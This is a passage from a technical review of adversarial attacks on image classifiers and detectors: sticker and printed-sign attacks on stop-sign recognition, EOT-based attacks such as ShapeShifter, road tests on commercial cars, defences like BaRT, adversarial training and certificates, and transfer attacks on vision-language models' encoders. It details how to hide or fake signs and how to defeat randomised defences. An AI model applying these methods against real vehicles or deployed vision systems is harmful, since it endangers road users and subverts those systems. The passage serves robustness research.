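Both classifiers almost always recognised clean stop signs. Stickers also fooled Inception v3, the network that OpenAI had attacked. One sticker made it classify a microwave as a "phone" from nine out of ten positions.

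The graffiti stickers failed from five positions, all within about 3 metres, and succeeded from every position farther away. These results may not refute the expectation that distance would protect a car, because the group cropped each sign out of its photograph by hand before classifying it, and both classifiers shrink their input to 32 by 32 pixels. After that, a sign at 12 metres looks much the same as one at 3 metres. The poster's results fit this explanation. From straight in front, LISA-CNN gave the target label a probability of 86% in the photograph from 3 metres and 78% in the one from 12 metres.

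Eykholt and colleagues later replaced the careful crops with partly random ones that kept most of the sign in the picture. With the abstract stickers, the rate at which LISA-CNN gave the attacker's chosen label fell from 100% to 70%, and the rate for GTSRB-CNN fell from 80% to 60%. LISA-CNN still gave some wrong label 90% of the time and GTSRB-CNN 100% of the time, so imprecise cropping more often led to a different wrong label than to the correct one.

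### The reply from Illinois

The Illinois group, whose first paper had prompted OpenAI's cat, responded to an earlier version of the sticker work in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the sticker group's photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones, although both did worse on small signs and YOLO lost them sooner. The group reported no rates, arguing that the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

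Their explanation is that close cropping removes most of the effects of distance and slant before the image reaches the classifier. A 32-pixel input may also make the attacker's task easier, because it has fewer pixels to overcome. They add that a classifier for neatly cropped road signs is useful only as part of a detector, so an attack on the classifier is no threat in itself.

Lu and colleagues also saw a theoretical puzzle. If a pattern stays adversarial across two angles and a range of distances, the network's errors must share some structure with changes of viewpoint, and it isn't obvious why they should. One possible explanation is that the network learned this structure from seeing objects in many views. Lu and colleagues thought it simpler to suppose that cropping had removed the changes of viewpoint. OpenAI's second cat picture had already stayed adversarial when zoomed and rotated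 without cropping, though they note that it had clearly been tampered with.

Running the signs through YOLO and Faster R-CNN tested transfer between models as well as the difference between detectors and classifiers, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Evtimov and Eykholt's group had made the signs to fool two classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and adversarial examples often fail to transfer from one classifier to another. A test of whether a detector resists attack has to use examples made to fool that detector. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical example that fooled a detector, and said that finding such a pattern or proving that none exists was an important challenge.

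Within a few months, by December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry themselves had made a stop sign that Faster R-CNN could not detect, though the alteration had to be very large and conspicuous. The sticker group extended its method to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), which describes stickers that make a detector miss a stop sign and inconspicuous ones that make it report one where there is none.

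### ShapeShifter: EOT against a detector

The clearest test of the Illinois challenge used EOT. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN with full access to its weights. At every step their program pastes the altered stop sign into a random background photograph, at a random size, angle and position, and then solves this problem:

minimise E[(1/m) Σᵢ loss(target, box i)] + c · ‖x′ − x‖²

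The sum runs over the m boxes that the detector's first stage proposes, so the sign has to fool the detector in all of them at once. The detector discards overlapping boxes by a rule that has no useful gradient, so Chen and colleagues run the first stage, treat the surviving boxes as fixed for that step, and compute the gradient through the second stage. They let the boxes change at the next step.

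They changed only the red part of the sign so that a person could still read the white letters, but the changes are still easy to see. They made one sign to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball, and one as anything but a stop sign. Then they photographed the printed signs indoors from the same 15 combinations of distance and angle that the sticker group used, and filmed them from a car that approached from about 60 metres at 8 to 24 km/h.

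| Sign | Target label, 15 positions | Stop sign missed or mislabelled, 15 positions | Frames from the car with a stop sign detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 87% | 93% | 1 of 405 |
| "Sports ball" | 40% | 93% | 0 of 445 |
| Any error | – | 73% | 0 of 367 |

Faster R-CNN missed the altered stop signs in all but one of 1,217 frames, although it found the real stop sign beside each of them in every frame. A majority vote over recent frames, as the first Illinois paper had proposed, would have made no difference in these three films. The camera moved through a wide range of distances, and nobody cropped the frames by hand. These results answer the question left open in 2017, at least for this detector.

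The attacker had less control over what the detector reported. The detector labelled the "person" sign a person in 47% of frames and the "sports ball" sign a ball in 36%. In most of the other frames it detected nothing where the sign stood. This limit matters little to an attacker who only wants the detector to fail to recognise the stop sign, because a car that ignores the sign is as dangerous as one that mistakes it for a ball.

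The failures also fit the earlier account of EOT. From 60 degrees off centre, at 1.5 metres, the detector recognised all three signs as stop signs, which Chen and colleagues attribute to leaving out the distortion of a slanted view. Fainter versions of the signs did much worse, so the group did not film them from the car. The detector labelled the fainter "person" sign as a person from only 13% of the positions. The "sports ball" sign looks as if somebody had painted a ball in one corner, but the "person" sign contains nothing recognisable as a person.

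The signs transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues showed the indoor photographs to seven of them and counted how often each still found a stop sign. Together, the seven detectors found one in 60 of 105 trials with the "person" sign, 75 with the "sports ball" sign and 102 with the third sign. Results varied sharply even between versions of Faster R-CNN, as one missed nearly every "person" sign and another found them all. Chen and colleagues add that a carmaker would be unlikely to use a general-purpose detector that looks for sports balls.

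### Signs in front of commercial cars

An attacker who doesn't know what software a car runs has to rely on transfer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured how well that works on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, made by best-selling brands in the United States, and do not say which results belong to which car. One car displays stop signs, two display speed limits, and one displays both.

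The group chose three attacks designed to hide signs, including Eykholt and colleagues' method, because each had fooled models it was not made for. None of the code was public, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original teams. They optimised each attack against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, printed the patches, and drove towards the signs at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park in sunny weather. With five combinations of car and sign type, there were 30 tests, and they ran each three times.

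In 28 of the 30 tests, the car displayed the sign correctly in every run. In the other two, it missed the sign every time. Both successful attacks were on one car's stop-sign function, and one of them worked in all three runs using a method whose original transfer rate was only 18.9%. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Three runs per test is a small sample, since an attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. Wang and colleagues answer that each drive towards the sign gives the car many chances to detect it, and that outcomes never varied within a test. They also estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, from which they tested four models. There is less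 doubt that these attacks can defeat a commercial system, and that success on one car is little evidence of success on another.

### Cars that remember a sign

Part of the explanation may be that some cars keep responding to a sign after it is out of sight. Wang and colleagues held up a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as though the sign were there. They had stored its type and position, and kept this information until they passed the spot.

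Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, the attack has to succeed in every stretch. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once:

hiding succeeds = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing succeeds = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

The way a car combines its frames can therefore matter more than the rate at which an attack fools single ones. Suppose an attack works in 82% of views, the turtle's rate, and the approach has five stretches:

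| How the car decides | A real sign disappears | A false sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one stretch only | 82% | 82% |
| Takes a majority of the five | 96% | 96% |
| Remembers any detection | 37% | Over 99.9% |

The formulas assume that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. Real successes probably cluster, which would bring both figures in the last row closer to 82%, but each would stay on the same side of it.

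Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to the three hiding attacks, using printed signs at distances up to 30 metres and the detectors the attacks were made for. Eykholt and colleagues' method almost always fooled its detector beyond 20 metres, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over all distances, but was an estimated 6.6% against a car with a memory. A second attack succeeded at least 56% of the time in every distance band. Its average was 87.1%, and its estimated success rate against a car with a memory was 45.1%. An attacker facing such a car should therefore optimise for the worst view, as Lou and colleagues argued for car camouflage, rather than for EOT's average.

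Simple attacks work well for creating false signs. One published method nests a small pattern for close range inside a larger one for long range, which raised the average success rate per frame by 22%. It made almost no difference against a car that also uses detections from earlier frames, because the version without nesting already had an estimated success rate of 98.2%.

Memory doesn't fully explain the road test results. The one car without sign memory still resisted all six attacks, and the car that twice missed its stop sign had sign memory. Much of the gap between the published success rates and the road results probably arose because the attacks didn't transfer to the cars' systems.

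### From a wrong frame to a wrong decision

Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars recorded only what appeared on the dashboard. A missing symbol endangers people if the driver relies on it or the car uses it to brake or set its speed, but the tests covered neither case. ShapeShifter used video from a phone on a windscreen, and its detector was not connected to the car's controls.

Much of the recent work is even further removed from real driving. Liang and colleagues measured the benefit of their gradient corrections for car camouflage in simulation. Yuan and Zhang's comparison with photographs suggests that rendered scenes can be a fair guide to what a camera would record, but it doesn't cover how a car would then act. Kong and colleagues' attack makes models give wrong answers to questions about traffic scenes, which doesn't show that it would make a car steer wrongly.

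*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether altered stop signs would add much danger. Signs blow over, some junctions lack them, and no detector finds every sign, so a safe car has to cope with a missing one anyway. An attacker could also hide a sign more easily by putting a bag over it. The argument is strong for attacks that hide signs, but it is weaker if people mistake the alteration for graffiti and leave it in place for months, since somebody would soon remove a bag. It is also weaker for false signs, because a car that remembers the signs it detects can be fooled by a single false detection.

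At least one attack has affected a car's steering. A survey by Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, describes experiments in which Tesla's Autopilot followed fake lane markings into oncoming traffic. The experiments targeted the car's lane-keeping function, so they show that a deceptive pattern can cause a wrong driving decision, but not that an altered stop sign would.

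## Whether transforming the input or retraining protects the classifier

A zoom of 1.002 can restore the label "tabby cat", so transforming every picture slightly before labelling it could protect a classifier. Luo and colleagues had already recovered most of the correct labels by cropping images in 2015. An attacker who knew about a fixed crop could optimise an image for it, so later defenders chose a new transformation at random for each picture. The attacker can't predict which transformation will be used, and an image made for one view usually fails in others.

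Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, built this defence from two operations. They enlarged each 299-pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position on a black square of 331 pixels. Together the sizes and positions allow 12,528 combinations, and the network needs no retraining. They tested the defence on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks had labelled correctly, using attackers who didn't know about it. These are the results for Inception v3:

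| Pictures | Correct without the defence | Correct with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 97.3% |
| One large step, budget of 2 brightness levels | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| One large step, budget of 10 levels | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation | 0% | 98.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also keeps the perturbation small | 0% | 96.9% |

The one-step attack survived best, as it did in Kurakin and colleagues' photographs. Xie and colleagues combined the defence with a network trained on adversarial images and came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

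### The attacker needs only the distribution

Xie and colleagues recognised that the strongest attacker would optimise over all 12,528 combinations, but they called this "computationally impossible" because it would take an extremely long time and might never converge. They instead tested attackers who optimised over one combination or a small fixed set. Against the strongest of these, Inception v3 still labelled 32.8% of the pictures correctly.

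EOT draws a few new combinations at each step, though, so it doesn't have to process them all. The attacker can't predict the next draw but can learn the distribution, which is part of the defence's design and stays the same from picture to picture. This distribution was also fairly mild, enlarging pictures by at most about 10%, much less than the zooms in the EOT test on 1,000 photographs.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the defence this way in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. With a budget of 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels, EOT lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% and produced the chosen target label every time. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten draws. This is a strict test, since an image that fools the classifier in 96.4% of draws would fool it ten times in a row only 69% of the time. They attribute the earlier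 attackers' failure to overfitting on a fixed set of combinations, which was also the problem with the five fixed zooms.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also attacked the defences from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017). Some crop and rescale the picture, compress it or reduce its number of colours. One deletes random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and another, called quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60% under attack. They lowered this to 0%, and the classifier again gave the target label every time. EOT alone defeated cropping and rescaling. For compression and colour reduction, which have no useful gradient, they ran the real operation but computed the gradient as if it had done nothing. They combined the two techniques against quilting and pixel deletion.

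"Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations" had presented these operations as having an advantage over adversarial training because they are hard to differentiate, whereas attackers can differentiate an adversarially trained network. But a missing gradient only makes an adversarial image harder to find. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this effect obfuscated gradients. They found that it was present in seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and that all seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

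They also list signs that an attack is failing for this reason. An attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed, because he could replace the whole picture. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, and random guessing shouldn't find adversarial images that a gradient-based attack missed. When tests of a defence don't meet these expectations, the attack is probably at fault, and its failure is little evidence that the classifier is robust.

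### A barrage of transformations

Defenders responded by using far more transformations. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) combined operations that attackers could defeat one at a time. Their defence, BaRT, applies up to ten transformations to each picture, chosen at random from 25 that include noise, zooms, colour changes and a swirl. The order and strengths are also random. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* gives the number of possible sequences of k transformations chosen from n as n!/(n − k)!, which is about 12 trillion for 10 chosen from 25, not counting the different strengths.

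NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports these accuracies on ImageNet:

| Classifier | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.0% |
| Inception v3, trained on adversarial images | 78% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% |

The claimed 24-fold improvement is the ratio of 36% to 1.5%. BaRT also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 11 percentage points.

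This was a better argument than the one based on unpredictability, because a wide enough distribution of transformations can leave the attacker with no successful perturbation. Replacing every pixel with noise does this, but the classifier then recognises nothing. BaRT's transformations might have disrupted the perturbation while leaving the object recognisable. With ten transformations, successive steps of the attack pointed in almost unrelated directions, which the team took as evidence that no single perturbation suited all the transformations. But inaccurate gradients would produce the same result even if such a perturbation existed.

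NVIDIA also defends BaRT by pointing to the computing time an attack needs. The team's attacks on BaRT took almost a year of computing time on one of the company's DGX machines, and the post compares this with cryptography, where breaking a code is possible in principle but takes far too much computation. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" had already rejected this kind of argument, on the ground that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Computing time can matter if it is long enough. But it depends on how much the gradient varies between draws rather than on the 12 trillion sequences, because EOT never has to go through them all.

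### How noisy gradients make a defence look strong

Suppose that raising one pixel value increases the classifier's average loss at a rate of 0.1, but that the rate in a single random view varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker takes sign steps, so all he needs is the right direction for each pixel. If every pixel behaves like this one, his results depend on the number of draws he averages:

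| Draws per step | Pixels moved in the right direction | Share of the possible gain from one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

The last column is the share of pixels moved the right way minus the share moved the wrong way. The classifier is equally vulnerable in all four rows, but an attacker who uses one draw and stops early would conclude that it is robust. Taking more steps also helps, because the errors partly cancel. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a result that, for well-behaved problems, the error from noise shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

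A re-evaluation of BaRT used a reimplementation because the original code and weights weren't public. On Imagenette, this version labelled 88.1% of unaltered pictures correctly. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the original attack, which used small networks to imitate BaRT's transformations, reduced accuracy to 52.3%. Using exact gradients wherever they exist reduced it to 25.2%. Inaccurate gradients therefore accounted for about half of the apparent robustness.

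To give random transformations their best chance, Sitawarin and colleagues then designed their own defence, using an automatic search to tune how strong each transformation is and how often it is applied. This defence withstood standard EOT fairly well, but their improved attack left only 6.3% of pictures correctly labelled. The improved attack averages the network's raw scores over random draws of the transformations, then computes the loss as the gap between the best wrong label's score and the right label's score. With the usual logarithmic loss, a view in which the network is confident of the right label contributes almost no gradient, even though the attacker most needs to change that view.

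The attack also gives more weight to gradients that bypass some of the network's layers, and carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps to average out noise. The new way of carrying over gradients lowered accuracy to 23% without the other changes, while the other changes without any carrying over left it at 51%. The full attack still needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off.

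After AutoAttack, a widely used set of four automated attacks, the classifier still labelled 85.5% of the pictures correctly, slightly below its 89.0% on unaltered ones. Sitawarin and colleagues explain that AutoAttack usually stops as soon as the classifier makes one mistake. Against a random defence, that mistake may be due to an unlucky draw, and the classifier may label the same image correctly the next time.

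The result for large pictures is fairly conclusive, although Sitawarin and colleagues used their strongest attack on their own tuned defence and not on BaRT itself. Random transformations did better on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) reported 29% for BaRT there and counted it among the few defences that had held up against tailored attacks. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020), however, concluded that classifiers that combine predictions from several transformed copies of a picture didn't provide the expected robustness.

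### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training changes the network itself. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst altered version of each picture:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ)], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training approximates it with PGD. Each training step attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked pictures correctly. With ten PGD steps per picture, training takes about eleven times as much computation as it would without the attacks.

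Sitawarin and colleagues compared adversarial training with random transformations. TRADES is a later variant of adversarial training. The last row gives results for their random transformations combined with adversarial training. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on Imagenette.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | Imagenette, unaltered | Imagenette, attacked |
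|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 81.9% | 45.3% | 78.3% | 37.1% |
| TRADES | 81.3% | 46.9% | 87.4% | 33.2% |
| Random transformations | 81.1% | 29.9% | 89.0% | 6.3% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 80.7% | 41.3% | 88.8% | 8.7% |

Adversarial training is clearly better under attack, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 8 to 17 percentage points. One explanation is that the network has to learn to classify images without the useful but non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

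Adding random transformations brought no further benefit. An attack that needs a thousand steps takes too much computation to repeat throughout training, so Sitawarin and colleagues trained the network against a 50-step version. The network learned to resist the weak images this version produced but not the ones from the full attack.

Adversarial training has also held up under scrutiny. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, it still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the results didn't contradict the original claims. But Athalye and colleagues noted that the method was hard to apply to ImageNet and that training on one kind of perturbation gave limited protection against others.

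### Small changes, moved changes and large ones

Adversarial training should offer some protection against EOT images, provided the perturbation stays within the budget ε used in training. Zooming or turning a picture usually averages neighbouring pixel values, and an average of changes between −ε and ε also lies between −ε and ε, so the transformed perturbation is still within the budget. In any one view, an EOT image is therefore an ordinary perturbed picture, usually weaker than one an attacker could make for that view alone. A classifier that correctly labels the transformed original, t(x), under every perturbation up to ε will also correctly label the EOT image in that view.

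This protection depends on the classifier being robust around the transformed picture t(x) as well as around x. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained to resist pixel perturbations were no better at classifying rotated images, so a rotated picture may already be misclassified or close to being misclassified. A camera can also enlarge the perturbation. If the exposure doubles every pixel value, a change of 8 levels becomes a change of 16.

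Training also does not discourage errors on changes larger than the budget. In the made-up classifier with 1,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.01 moved the score by 10 points. A picture with a margin of 12 points would still be classified correctly after that change, but not after a change of 0.013 per pixel. The oil-filter cat's budget of 0.05 exceeds the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 0.031, and the turtle and the altered stop signs needed much more visible changes. Robust accuracy under a small budget is therefore poor evidence of how a classifier would handle most of the physical attacks on solid objects and signs.

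### What a certificate proves

Robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack may lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within a stated range can alter the label.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) list adversarial training and two kinds of certificate as the established approaches to robustness. One kind of certificate calculates a bound on the network's behaviour over all permitted changes to the image. The other, randomised smoothing, labels perhaps a thousand noisy copies of the image and combines the predictions, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Randomised smoothing uses randomness, as BaRT does, but its guarantee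 holds even if the attacker knows the noise distribution exactly.

The same mathematics can apply to rotation. Suppose the defender turns each picture by random angles that follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and the correct label comes up with probability p, which is above one half. An attacker who turns the picture by a degrees beforehand only moves the centre of the bell curve by a. In the worst case, the probability of the correct label falls to

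Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |a|/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. This stays above one half as long as

|a| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 10 degrees and p is 0.9, the label is safe for turns of up to 12.8 degrees in either direction. If p is 0.99, the limit is 23.3 degrees. The defender has to estimate p from samples. If all of 1,000 random turns give the correct label, then by the rule of three p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, so the certificate can't extend beyond about 27.5 degrees. A larger σ widens the range, but the classifier then has to recognise pictures turned much further, which lowers p.

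The formula assumes that rotating an image by 5 degrees and then by 10 is the same as rotating it once by 15. This is slightly false because rotating twice blends the pixels twice and loses the corners, so a full proof also has to bound the difference.

The method that bounds the network's behaviour has a different problem with rotation. It can calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel takes over a range of angles and carry these intervals through the network, but the intervals also allow combinations of pixel values that no rotation produces. A wider range of angles adds more of these combinations for the proof to cover, so the method works best on small pieces of the range.

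A rotation certificate proves that the classifier's label for the picture it receives won't change when that picture is rotated. This doesn't protect against OpenAI's cat, because if the picture is already an EOT image, the certificate may prove that the classifier will call it a "desktop computer" at every angle. Geometric certificates address attacks in which someone chooses a view that the classifier gets wrong, without altering the picture itself. Ruling out EOT images requires a proof that covers the perturbation and the rotation together.

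Certificates for pixel changes also cover only a narrow range of perturbations on large pictures. Suppose the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier then gives the correct label with probability 0.99. The same formula certifies every perturbation with a straight-line length below 0.58. Changing all 268,203 of Inception v3's input values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a length of 16.2, about 28 times that limit.

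### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to make a classifier robust without adversarial training or a certificate. They argue that people recognise an object from a stream of slightly different views as their eyes move, whereas a network is usually given one still picture. Their classifier receives copies of a picture at four resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across for CIFAR), each with random noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and colour, and labels all the copies together.

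The defense also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an altered image of a dog makes the final layer classify it as a car, the earlier layers still mostly respond as they would to a dog. They therefore take predictions from many layers and combine them with a rule called CrossMax, designed to stop one badly fooled layer from deciding the result.

Suppose three layers give a cat image "cat" and "dog" scores of (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 20), and the attacker has fooled only the last layer. Averaging gives 3 for "cat" and 8.7 for "dog", so the label is wrong. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score, which leaves (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts each label's highest remaining score, which is zero for both here. Finally, it takes the middle score for each label, or in some versions another fixed rank such as the third highest. "Cat"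 gets 0 and "dog" gets −1, so the label is correct.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their models still correctly classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 48% of CIFAR-100 pictures (the same kind of picture, but with 100 labels) under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, which they said beat the best previous models by 5 and 9 points. This implies that those models had reached about 73% and 42% by 2024.

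Attacks on the classifier also produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which seemed to be further evidence of robustness. If an attacker has to make the image look like a dog to get the label "dog", the classifier is behaving much as a person would.

Zhang and colleagues found that the attacks had been too weak. They trained the defence with its public code and attacked 100 pictures from each collection, adding one improvement at a time:

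| Attack | CIFAR-10 correct | CIFAR-100 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made against a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax had hidden much of the defence's weakness. It passes on only one layer's score for each label, so the attacker's gradient covers only that layer, and after a small step a different layer's score may be passed on instead. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average gave the attacker a usable gradient, and the resulting images also fooled the original defence. Adding EOT at this stage lowered accuracy by only another 3 to 5 points, although the final attack used up to 100 draws per step.

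An existing test would have revealed the problem. It replaces the network's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial version nearby, then runs the attack. The attack used in the original evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test the versions with adversarial training, which weren't public. The first version of their paper also contained an error and reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. When Fort ran the code, the perturbation grew from 8 brightness levels to 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 over the first four rounds, and could have reached 160. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and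 the table comes from their corrected version. They now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

In Fort's own preliminary test, the classifier still labelled more than 20% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly, compared with 13.8% in the corrected evaluation. He used a stronger version of the defence, so the figures don't necessarily conflict. His figure is also an upper limit, since another attack might lower it. Even if it holds, it is far below the original 48%.

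Fort raises a more basic objection to counting these attacks as successes. He showed a lecture audience two altered pictures with a short list of possible labels, and most people agreed with the classifier that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. If people also see a road, it is odd to call the classifier's answer an error. But the test was informal and used only two pictures and a few labels. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were recognisable, so a changed appearance can't account for all the failures. They also point to ME-Net, an earlier defence that had interpretable perturbations but was only slightly robust.

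### Models that describe pictures in words

Current vision-language models often rely on a shared image encoder, such as CLIP or SigLIP, which converts the picture into numbers for the language model. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that weaknesses in these encoders carry over to every system built on them, including robots. Retraining only the language model wouldn't remove such a weakness, because the error occurs earlier, in the encoder.

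In 2026, Zhao and colleagues' transfer attack succeeded on GPT-6 Astra for 53% of picture pairs with a budget of 16 brightness levels. The remaining 47% isn't a robust accuracy like those for CIFAR-10, because an attack that fails to produce the target description can still cause a wrong one, and these attackers had no access to the model's gradients. An attacker with gradient access could probably succeed more often at the same budget.
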